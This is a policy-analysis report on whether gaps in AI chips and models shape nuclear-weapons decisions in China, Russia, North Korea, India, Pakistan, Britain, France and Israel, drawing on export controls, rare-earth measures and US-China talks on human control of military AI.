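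Other Chinese analysts see underwater drones as an opportunity. They think China could build the drones cheaply and station them in the narrow waters that American missile submarines must cross, where the drones would follow any submarine they detect. A researcher at Beijing's University of International Relations gives a defensive reason for studying the subject: China has fewer missile submarines than other nuclear powers, and its submarines perform worse.

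Chinese military writers worry more about cyber attacks than about drones, or at least they describe the danger in more detail. In 2021 analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that AI-assisted attacks might paralyse nuclear weapons systems before anyone could identify the attacker. They thought the pressure to fire would be especially strong in a country that planned to launch on warning. Chinese authors often cite American attempts to hack and sabotage North Korea's weapons programme. Jiang adds that in October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time. Some of the defences that Chinese analysts recommend do not require Nvidia chips, such as more backup links and a network layout that outsiders cannot easily map.

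Chinese experts disagree about using AI in early warning. Some hope that software could tell real alarms from false ones, giving leaders more time. Others point out that it would have few real examples to train on, and that an enemy could feed it misleading data or circulate faked videos of leaders. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see the country's no-first-use policy as the better safeguard, because it relieves time pressure and allows a simpler command system. The government seems to want both the policy and better early warning, since its white paper repeats the no-first-use pledge and lists early warning and "rapid response" among the abilities China is building.

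Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese arms-control specialist, says that missile defence alarms these experts most. Many also worry about AI, but mainly because it might cause a crisis to escalate by accident. Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on the subject draws heavily on Western writing. Much of it may therefore repeat American debates, and it is weak evidence of what the PLA has learned from its own intelligence.

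### Tong Zhao's political explanation

Zhao divides explanations of China's nuclear build-up into technical and political ones. In the technical explanation, China needs more weapons because American missile defences, accurate missiles and surveillance have made its existing ones less likely to survive and reach their targets. In the political explanation, Chinese leaders want a larger arsenal because they think it will make the United States treat China with more caution and respect. Zhao thinks politics is the main cause and gives four reasons.

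China's build-up was sudden, although American forces have improved gradually. China did not expand its arsenal much after the United States launched a large missile-defence programme in 1983 or left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Silos are also a poor answer to missile defence, which manoeuvring missiles or better decoys would defeat more cheaply. Shortly before the silos became public, senior Chinese experts were saying that the deterrent was largely credible, and many still do not understand the military reason for the build-up. The government said nothing about the silos at first and state media claimed they were windmills, although Beijing could have blamed American weapons for them.

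The last two reasons are weaker than they look. Zhao also argues that Xi has sidelined the traditional nuclear experts, so their surprise is little evidence of what the planners were thinking. China long protected its small arsenal by keeping its size secret, as the Brookings essay explains, so it might have kept quiet about the silos whatever its motive for building them.

Zhao acknowledges that silos have a clear military use, because they make a disarming attack harder. The Pentagon counts at least 300 in the three new fields. Aiming two warheads at each would take 600, about a third of all the warheads the United States deploys. *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), which summarises a workshop at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gives China's vulnerability to such an attack more weight than Zhao does. The participants thought that Beijing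 still considered itself exposed to an American nuclear first strike, and that this was a key factor in its planning.

Silos would also make sense for a government that feared AI-assisted tracking of its mobile launchers, because a silo does not have to stay hidden to survive. The Tsinghua researchers described that fear three years before outside analysts found the silo fields. But no public Chinese document connects the silos to that fear, and a government that just wanted many missiles ready to launch quickly would also have built them.

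### Whether chip controls drove any of the build-up

The October 2022 rules came too late to have started the expansion. Xi's instructions to the nuclear forces, most of which Zhao collected from speeches and party documents, go back a decade further:

| Date | Nuclear decisions and signs of growth | American technology controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | Xi calls for a "powerful" missile force, makes it a full military service and tells it to move faster | Refusal of Intel chips for a Chinese supercomputer (2015) |
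| 2018–2020 | Xi tells the navy to expand its nuclear forces massively; the party's plan calls for "high-level strategic deterrent" systems | Restrictions on Huawei (2019) and on its foreign chip suppliers (2020) |
| 2021 | Xi orders the PLA to "accelerate" those systems; analysts find the silo fields | Listing of seven more supercomputing organisations |
| October 2022 | Xi calls for a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" | First rules on advanced AI chips |

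Xi made the October 2022 announcement days after the first chip rules, but in a party report that had taken months to draft. The restrictions on Huawei are a more plausible influence, since they came before Xi's order to accelerate. But they were only one of many grievances; Zhao also mentions Western criticism over Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and suspicions that Washington wanted to overthrow the Communist Party. In 2020 the Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that China faced its worst international environment since 1989 and should prepare for armed confrontation with the United States. Nobody outside the leadership can tell how much the treatment of Huawei added to this sense of threat.

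Warhead numbers since 2022 are also inconclusive. SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025, after three years of chip controls, so there is no sign that tighter controls sped up growth. But countries have to plan plutonium supply and warhead factories years ahead, so any response to the controls might not show up in the stockpile until later.

Chinese leaders' confidence is another reason to doubt that the chip gap has driven them to desperate measures. In the bargaining model, a state is most dangerous when it is still strong but expects a steep decline. Arroyo and colleagues report that Beijing thinks the strategic balance is moving in its favour. Zhao goes further and describes a belief in Beijing that the United States is the one that fears decline and may turn to extreme measures as China catches up. On this view, China's best protection is to catch up sooner. However,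 the workshop took place in December 2025, and the AI advances of 2026 may have shaken that confidence.

### Early warning and home-made chips

AI is most likely to affect how fast China's leaders make a nuclear decision through the country's new warning system. Saalman cites American research describing a growing network of radars and satellites that sends data to joint command posts for analysis. In a nuclear war, orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, to the launch units. AI could help analyse the warning data, but there is no public evidence of how far China already uses it for this.

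Beijing has chosen self-reliance in chips over the quickest way to get more computing power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they could buy under licence because China was building up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Beijing thought its nuclear forces would soon be defenceless without better chips, it would probably have taken every H200 it could get. But these are civilian sales, and the PLA may be getting what it needs by other routes.

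### Rare earths

China's mineral controls are its most direct answer to American restrictions, because they affect the production of American weapons. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and later for graphite and antimony. In December 2024, after new American chip rules, it went further and banned exports of some of these minerals to the United States. It has since added controls on rare earths, and some of its measures are now on hold:

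| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
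| Licences for five more rare earths and for some goods made abroad with Chinese materials | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

After Xi and President Trump met in South Korea in late October 2025, China suspended for a year the export controls it had announced that month. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026; Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). The controls would have covered holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, as well as some processing equipment and battery materials. They would also have applied to goods made in other countries, an approach copied from the American foreign direct product rule.

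The measures still in force matter more to weapons makers. Missile magnets depend on dysprosium and terbium, and Chinese officials decide on each export licence separately. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explained that even where China has suspended its ban on a mineral, exporters still need ordinary licences and may not sell to American military users. China has thus eased the pressure on American commerce but can still restrict American arms production.

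It has used that power cautiously. Washington issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended the expiring suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thought reviving the suspended rare-earth controls would wreck the trade truce. She said China wanted to work through Trump and friendly officials to prevent further chip restrictions. Both suspensions expire in January, so Beijing can reconsider if those talks fail.

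### Talks on AI and nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That remains the two countries' most precise public commitment on AI, although neither has defined "human control". Saalman points out that the Chinese government used broader language in its 2025 white paper, calling for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without specifying nuclear ones. China has also declined to endorse two international declarations on military AI, one of which emphasised human control over nuclear use.

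When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that their armed forces planned a memorandum on crisis communication. Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in charge, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November the two sides had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

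Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control, but did not mention the military. Trump said only that they had agreed guardrails were good.

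Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 statement but sets a weaker standard, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in a few seconds is "involved" in the decision but may not meaningfully control it. Jiang wants the two governments to discuss what human control means. He also proposes that they promise not to attack AI systems in each other's nuclear command, and that they keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles, starting in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea.

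Xi, Trump and Putin declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but set no date for their promised dialogue on nuclear risks, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still insists that the United States and Russia make large cuts before it accepts limits of its own. Xi did propose a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

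American and Chinese officials can easily misunderstand each other in these talks. Xi and Trump agreed to draw up a plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". American nuclear planners use "strategic stability" in its narrow military sense, but Zhao explains that Chinese leaders mean the relationship as a whole, and above all American acceptance of Communist Party rule and China's core interests. By that definition, a new chip restriction damages strategic stability even if it affects no nuclear weapons.

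Restrictions have also made it harder for nuclear experts to meet. According to the Brookings essay, American and Chinese weapons laboratories ran an exchange programme in the 1990s, which ended after the House committee that examined China's supercomputers also accused China of stealing warhead designs. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the PLA's Equipment Development Department for buying Russian arms. The department and its units had supplied much of the expertise for talks on strategic stability.

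### Evidence that would link the AI gap to nuclear decisions

The most direct evidence would be a leaked or published Chinese document that gives American AI, or China's shortage of chips, as the reason for a particular nuclear programme. General complaints about containment would not be enough, because Beijing makes them about many American policies. PLA textbooks may contain clues, since the armed forces revise them every few years and outsiders can compare editions.

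China's purchases and patrols could be better evidence of which threats Beijing fears than its warhead count, because more warheads would help against almost any threat. Covers for roads, convincing decoy launchers and more frequent peacetime patrols would suggest a fear of surveillance, and new backup links for nuclear command a fear of cyber attack. If these measures increased sharply soon after an American AI breakthrough, such as the discovery of weaknesses in internet cryptography announced in December 2026, the case that the two were connected would be stronger.

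If Chinese negotiators asked for access to chips, or limits on American AI surveillance, in return for limits on nuclear weapons, that would also be evidence that the AI gap affects China's nuclear policy. So far their main public condition concerns the size of the American and Russian arsenals. If China's stockpile kept growing at about the same rate whether Washington tightened or loosened its chip rules, that would support Zhao's view that the causes are mainly political and predate 2022.

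## Seven states that depend on others for chips and models

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States and China make leading AI chips or train their own frontier models. Britain, France, Israel and India buy American technology freely, but the American government or an American company could cut them off. Pakistan can buy American chips under licence and gets most of its weapons from China. Russia smuggles chips and downloads Chinese models, while North Korea relies on old hardware, false identities and Russian help.

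| State | Main source of AI chips | Main source of advanced models | Who could most easily cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nvidia, bought openly | American companies | United States |
| France | Nvidia, bought openly | Mistral (a French company) and American companies | United States, mainly for chips |
| Israel | Nvidia, bought openly | American companies | American government and cloud companies |
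| India | Nvidia, bought openly | American companies, open-weight models and smaller Indian ones | United States |
| Pakistan | Nvidia, under licence | American and Chinese companies | United States for chips, China for weapons |
| Russia | Stocks from before 2022 and smuggled Nvidia chips | Chinese open-weight models and weaker Russian ones | China |
| North Korea | Old consumer hardware, as far as outsiders know | Open-weight models and accounts opened under false names | China and Russia |

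How exposed a state feels depends more on how far it is in AI from the rival it fears than on how far it is from the leader. Britain and France are far behind the United States but ahead of Russia, the main target of their deterrents. Pakistan's gap with India is much smaller than its gap with the United States, but it matters more to Pakistan because India might attack it.

### Russia's shortage of chips

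Russia makes no advanced chips and built its supercomputers with Nvidia parts before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). The Ukrainian military analyst Sokolov writes in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that Russia hopes by 2030 to master 28-nanometre production, a technology that dates from 2011. Until then it has to import or smuggle chips.

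Smuggling works for small quantities of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia chips reach Russia at a premium through China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform, which holds up to 20 Nvidia H200s. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a full machine would have about 2,800 gigabytes. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 would need about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. One server full of smuggled H200s could therefore run one of the best models that anyone can download, though not for many users at once.

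Smuggled servers are also hard to maintain. Without the manufacturer's support, a breakdown could force a company to replace the whole system, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*, a report on why Russian models trail Chinese ones. Companies therefore have to buy spares or risk losing part of their computing power.

China has not solved Russia's chip shortage. German Gref, who runs Sberbank, the state-owned bank behind Russia's GigaChat model, said in May 2026 that he hoped to use Chinese chips. According to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* (2026), ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba want the same chips. A person who knew of Gref's talks in China, cited by AsiaOne, called them inconclusive. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so to supply Sberbank, Beijing would have to put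 it ahead of China's own companies.

Chinese models are much easier to get. Russian businesses like them because they are cheap and run on Russian servers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). The businesses can keep the models they have downloaded but depend on China for better ones.

Russians disagree about how far behind they are. Gref puts Russian models about six months behind Chinese ones and Chinese models six months behind American ones. A government-backed AI centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics puts Russia three to five years behind both countries in generative AI. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, these lags imply very different shares of the leader's computing power:

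- One year behind: 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 33 per cent
- Three years behind: 1 ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 per cent
- Five years behind: 1 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 0.4 per cent

Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* gives Russia 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, against 30.9 in China and 50.4 in the United States. Russia's capacity is about 3.6 per cent of America's, and its older chips do less computing per megawatt, which is consistent with the longer estimate of its lag. Gref's estimate could still be right if Russian developers save computing power by learning from Chinese open-weight models, but he has a reason to be optimistic because GigaChat is his bank's product.

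Limited electricity and Ukrainian attacks make it harder for Russia to expand its data centres. About 80 per cent of them are in Moscow and St Petersburg, where the power grids are close to their limits. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sberbank and Yandex sites that hold roughly 11 per cent of the country's data-centre capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that most services soon returned but that full repairs could take six months. Building new centres underground would protect them but cost 40 per cent more.

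The strikes are a rare example of a physical attack on a nuclear-armed state's AI industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats such attacks as a possible deterrent to a race for superintelligence. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war and the targets were ordinary commercial data centres, so the case is weak evidence of how a leading AI state would react to sabotage in peacetime.

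Russia is now looking abroad for data centres, and a new decree lets Russian companies use them if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is one candidate. Its president has invited Sberbank and Yandex to expand there, and Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. If each server holds eight chips, the full order would come to 2,400 chips. Under the American rental rule, customers from Russia, China and other embargoed countries could together use only about 223 of them, or 9 per cent, before the supplier needed a licence. Sberbank has been under American blocking sanctions since 2022, so renting to it would carry further risks. Neither Sberbank nor Yandex has said whether it will move any work abroad.

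### How the Russian armed forces use what they have

Russia uses military AI mainly in drone warfare. Its weapons contain cheap Nvidia modules, and its armed forces have a drone organisation, Rubicon, that Sokolov compares to a start-up. Rubicon uses software to combine intercepted radio signals and locate Ukrainian drone operators, whom Russian forces then attack. A Russian defence-industry source claimed in 2025 that all new drone models in the combat zone could lock on to a target and finish the attack without an operator.

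According to Bloomberg, as relayed by Charter 97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026), the war also gives Russia's army unique data for improving weapons, but Russia is unlikely to build frontier models. Without such models, the data should help most with battlefield tasks and much less with cyber operations or weapons design.

Russian officials worry about depending on foreign technology. President Putin said in November 2025 that "critical dependence on foreign AI systems is unacceptable" and ordered that a headquarters be set up to direct the industry. Igor Ashmanov, a software entrepreneur close to the Kremlin, warned that officials who use Western language models will leak state secrets. The German newspaper Bild am Sonntag obtained internal documents from a Russian military software supplier that described the army's alarm about its reliance on hardware from Intel,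 AMD and Nvidia, according to Charter 97's *Western Chip Sanctions Hit Russia's Military* (2025).

### Why Russia leans on nuclear weapons

Russian military writers fear American missiles and missile defences more than American AI. CNA (2025), an American defence research organisation, studied their work and found that their main worry is an American attack on Russia's command posts and nuclear forces with precise conventional missiles at the start of a war. They fear that missile defences might then stop any surviving missiles that Russia launched. They also believe that losses in Ukraine have worsened Russia's conventional disadvantage against NATO. Most want more "asymmetric" weapons, which avoid competing with the United States where it is strongest.

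Nuclear weapons are the most important of these. In early 2026 the American command responsible for nuclear forces estimated that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them for long-range forces and up to 2,000 for use within a region such as Europe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that this was the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. CEPA, a Washington think tank, interprets the 2020 and 2024 changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine partly as an attempt to make up for weak conventional forces.

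In 2018 Putin also announced six new weapons, most of which were meant to get past American defences. Their record is uneven, as Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, explains:

| Weapon | What it is | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy intercontinental missile | Four of five tests apparently failed; satellite images suggest it may be entering service |
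| Avangard | Manoeuvring glider carried by a long-range missile | Tested in 2018; nobody outside Russia has verified its readiness |
| Kinzhal | Missile launched from aircraft | Used in Ukraine with conventional warheads; Ukraine says it has shot some down |
| Zircon | Fast missile launched from ships, submarines or land | Used in Ukraine with conventional warheads |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | At least 13 tests since 2016, with two partial successes before an apparently successful long flight in October 2025 |
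| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo | Tested in October 2025; actual status unclear |

Russia announced these weapons four years before it lost access to American chips, so the shortage cannot explain them. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, the Russian arms-control researcher Stefanovich (2025) attributes them to the American decision to build missile defences without limits. He worries about newer technology, especially attacks on the networks that carry nuclear orders, but thinks AI could also help warning systems and satellites give a clearer picture. He sees American calls for human control of nuclear AI as rather cynical, because the United States also wants to use AI in its own nuclear command.

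Russia's armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 links AI to its arsenal more directly. According to Russian media reports cited by Sokolov, it will bring AI into the strategic nuclear forces and uncrewed delivery systems such as Poseidon. Sokolov sees a danger of experiments with AI in nuclear command, but the reports don't make clear what AI would do, and its role could be limited to maintenance or navigation. Poseidon, a torpedo meant to cross an ocean without a crew, would need considerable autonomy even if only people could order its launch.

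Russian officials still present the nuclear arsenal as their ultimate guarantee. According to Irtafax's *кремль знову заговорив про ядерну зброю після заяви Кушнера*, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, argued on 23 November 2026 that catastrophic damage from conventional attacks could make a preventive nuclear strike possible, though he acknowledged that the published doctrine does not expressly provide for one. The same report says that Putin had assured American negotiators he did not intend to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Lemon's *Russia Prioritizing Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure as NATO Tensions Spike* reports that in late November a deputy defence minister listed facilities for nuclear forces among the top construction priorities.

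### North Korea

Outsiders know very little about North Korea's AI hardware. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy reported in 2025 that one of the North's AI institutes had used an old Nvidia graphics card designed for video games. North Korean scientists have published papers on face recognition, reactor safety and war games, some with Chinese co-authors, but the papers do not show what the armed forces use. UN sanctions and the American embargo make it almost impossible for North Korea to buy AI hardware lawfully.

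Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities. Their wages, like the cryptocurrency North Korea steals, help fund its government. The United States can close such accounts when it or the companies detect them, but it cannot stop North Korea from downloading an open-weight model and running it in China.

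In March 2025, North Korean state media said that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. That September, Kim called military AI a top priority. State media also showed larger drones that look like the American Global Hawk and Reaper. None of this shows how well the drones recognise targets, and the larger ones may have much poorer sensors and software than the American aircraft they resemble.

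North Korea has sent Russia troops, shells and missiles since 2023, and Russia appears to be giving it military technology as part of the exchange. A group of 11 countries that monitors sanctions reported in May 2025 that Russia had supplied air-defence and jamming equipment and helped improve North Korean missiles with data from their use in Ukraine. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Russia had also agreed to help North Korea make long-range attack drones, though Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to the alliance. South Korean newspapers have reported that Russia transferred submarine reactor parts, but the public evidence for this is much weaker.

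No public source shows that Russia has supplied North Korea with advanced AI chips, and Russia has few to spare. Russian combat footage and drone software might be more useful to North Korea. A submarine reactor could do far more for North Korea's second-strike capability than chips, footage or software if it allowed missile submarines to stay hidden at sea for months.

North Korea's fear of losing its nuclear forces is explicit in a 2022 law, which says that if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This could mean only that officers have orders to fire, not that a computer would launch the strike. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leaders and missiles in a war, and better AI could help it and the United States find them. If Horowitz is right that an insecure deterrent tempts a state to automate, North Korea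 would be tempted to do so with some of the poorest technology among the nine nuclear-armed states.

### India and Pakistan

India has moved much closer to American technology than Pakistan has. In January 2023 Washington and New Delhi launched an initiative on critical technologies that covered AI, chips and joint weapons production, and in February 2025 they replaced it with a programme called TRUST. Because American export rules treat India as a partner, its chip designers may also qualify as "authorized" under the November 2026 rule.

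The Indian government is using this access to build up computing power. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion, and by late 2025 the programme offered researchers and companies about 38,000 subsidised AI processors. This is a large increase for India, which built its PARAM supercomputers after the US government refused to let it buy a Cray supercomputer. But the processors are mostly American designs, and Tata's new chip factory in Gujarat cannot replace them because it will make 28-nanometre and older chips.

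Pakistan has no publicly visible programme that is comparable. It approved a national AI policy in 2025 and set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for cryptocurrency mining and AI data centres. That is more than the capacity of all Russia's data centres, but the AI data centres would still need chips. Pakistan's air force has run an AI centre since 2020.

Pakistan depends on China for weapons. China supplied 81 per cent of its major arms imports between 2020 and 2024, according to SIPRI. These include J-10C fighters and air-defence missiles, and eight submarines are on order. China also builds and launches satellites for Pakistan and gives Pakistan's armed forces access to the BeiDou navigation system. Pakistan can therefore get sensors and software built into complete weapons without developing them, but China decides how good they are and can withhold updates or spare parts.

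India discloses little about AI in its nuclear forces. Saalman cites an Indian laboratory director who said in 2025 that AI was helping streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni series. India's Rafale fighters, which can also carry nuclear weapons, have an imaging system that works up to 100 times as fast as earlier ones. But a 2022 defence ministry report on AI does not contain the word "nuclear". Retired officers have been more open. Prakash Menon, a former general, argued in 2023 that India should declare that it will never let AI launch nuclear weapons on its own.

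### Pakistan's fears and India's answers

Pakistani strategists fear that India could combine satellites, drones, accurate missiles and missile defences to disarm Pakistan. India might strike the warheads in their central storage sites or watch the convoys that disperse them in a crisis. AI could help search the images. In 2024 India approved 52 new surveillance satellites. MacDonald estimates that following mobile launchers continuously takes about that many radar satellites, but India's plan also includes other kinds.

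The political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang gave this fear some support in a 2019 article, *India's Counterforce Temptations*. They argued that India was acquiring more accurate and responsive forces than it needed to retaliate against cities, and that some Indian officials were attracted to the idea of destroying Pakistan's long-range weapons before Pakistan could use them.

Indian officials reply that India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and needs its satellites and longer-range missiles to deter China. The pledge may not reassure Pakistan. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said in 2019 that India's future policy would depend on circumstances, and the pledge does not rule out a conventional attack on nuclear bases. Indian leaders also accuse Pakistan of using nuclear threats to protect terrorists. After the fighting of May 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said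 India would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

The difficulty of finding every launcher is probably more reassuring than the pledge. Pakistan has also developed a missile with several warheads to get past Indian defences and has tested a cruise missile for submarines. If it puts the cruise missile on its new Chinese submarines, India will find a disarming attack much harder.

### What the fighting of May 2025 showed

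On 7 May 2025 India attacked sites in Pakistan that it linked to militants, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later acknowledged unspecified losses. The two countries then exchanged drone and missile attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May.

Pakistan's success in the air suggests that foreign technology can make up for a weaker domestic industry. Pakistani officials told Reuters that their forces had linked Chinese fighters with radar aircraft and other sensors to give pilots a shared picture of the battle. An Indian general said that China had also supplied live information about Indian deployments. Pakistan's army chief denied that his country had received outside help. Neither side has published data that would separate AI's contribution from that of ordinary radar, long-range missiles and training.

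India did better with precision strikes. Its cruise missiles hit several air bases on 10 May, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. A former American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was an attack on its nuclear command. On 10 May, Pakistan's military also said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one had taken place.

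An Indian general later said AI had helped combine intelligence and identify targets during the operation, and claimed 94 per cent accuracy. He did not publish the test behind that figure. Air bases are also large and fixed, so hitting them is no evidence that India can find a truck carrying a nuclear missile. There is no public evidence that India tried to find one.

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the fighting had shown the danger of military AI, citing India's use of autonomous munitions and of missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Pakistani commanders cannot tell which kind an incoming missile carries, and it may arrive within minutes. Pakistan's main announced response, however, was a separate conventional rocket force, created in August 2025, which could give it more ways to answer an Indian attack without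 using nuclear weapons.

General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, said in July 2025 that the country could not rely on imported technology for crucial missions. That same month, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner, although India had imposed no such sanctions. Nayara sued and regained the services about a week after losing them.

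### Britain and France

Britain has accepted more dependence on the United States than France has. It draws its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, though it makes its own warheads and its prime minister alone can order their use. It takes a similar approach to AI. Isambard-AI, its main public AI supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the government plans to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The armed forces are building a "digital targeting web" to link sensors and weapons, and signed a partnership with the American company Palantir in 2025.

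A government-commissioned plan said in January 2025 that Britain should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". So far Britain's strengths are in testing and research. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The government's AI Security Institute examines leading models before release, so British officials know things about them that most governments don't, but this access gives Britain no right to keep using the models.

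Losing access could weaken Britain's cyber defences. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. One attempt cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski think the danger from dependence is still mostly in the future, because basic failures such as unpatched software account for most successful intrusions. They add that access could disappear for commercial reasons, since many AI developers have large debts and unproven businesses.

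France has its own model developer, Mistral, founded in 2023. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the French armed forces can use Mistral's models on French-controlled systems. The agreement also covers the atomic energy commission, whose military division designs France's nuclear warheads, but the government has not said that the commission uses the models for weapons work. France's military AI agency has a budget of about €300 million a year and a supercomputer for secret data. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, warned in 2024 that the French military would fall behind if it missed the shift to AI.

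Sixty years after Plan Calcul, France can assemble its own supercomputers but still needs American processors for the fastest ones. Orange, a French company, and America's Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the military AI supercomputer with Nvidia processors. France agreed in 2025 to buy Atos's supercomputer business, which builds machines for simulating nuclear explosions, but one of those machines also uses Nvidia chips. With Mistral, France would still have working models after an order like the one that cut off foreign users in June 2026, but Mistral could not replace chips that wore out during a long embargo.

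Neither Britain nor France has publicly said that an AI gap threatens its nuclear forces. If Russia learned to find their submarines, most of their warheads would be at risk, but the United States and China are more likely to make such a breakthrough. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Israel and the Microsoft case

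Israel contributes more to the American chip industry than most US allies. Nvidia's largest development centre outside the United States is in Israel, and engineers there design much of the networking equipment that links AI chips. Yet the November 2026 rule treats Israeli chip designers less favourably than Indian ones. Holland & Knight explain that the restrictions apply to companies that package and test finished chips as well as to factories, so an Israeli designer could not avoid them by moving only the last stage of production.

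Israel develops its own targeting software, including Lavender, a system that suggested people in Gaza as targets. Stefanovich cites Lavender as a case in which people merely approve a machine's recommendations. But Israel relies heavily on American cloud companies. The Associated Press found that the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI models nearly 200 times as much in March 2024 as it did just before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

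In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened an inquiry and found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September it said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It left its other contracts with the Israeli military in place.

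No government ordered Microsoft to withdraw. The company enforced its own rules after employees and activists pressed it to act. An Israeli official said the decision did no operational harm. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Israel's experience suggests that a customer can manage the loss of one supplier if it has warning and can find another. Moving the data would be much harder if every American company had to withdraw at once.

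Ten days before Microsoft's announcement, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Israel faced growing isolation and needed to make more of its own weapons. He was not talking about nuclear forces, which Israel neither confirms nor denies having. No public statement connects those forces to AI or to foreign cloud services, and Israel has no nuclear-armed rival with a clear lead over it in AI.

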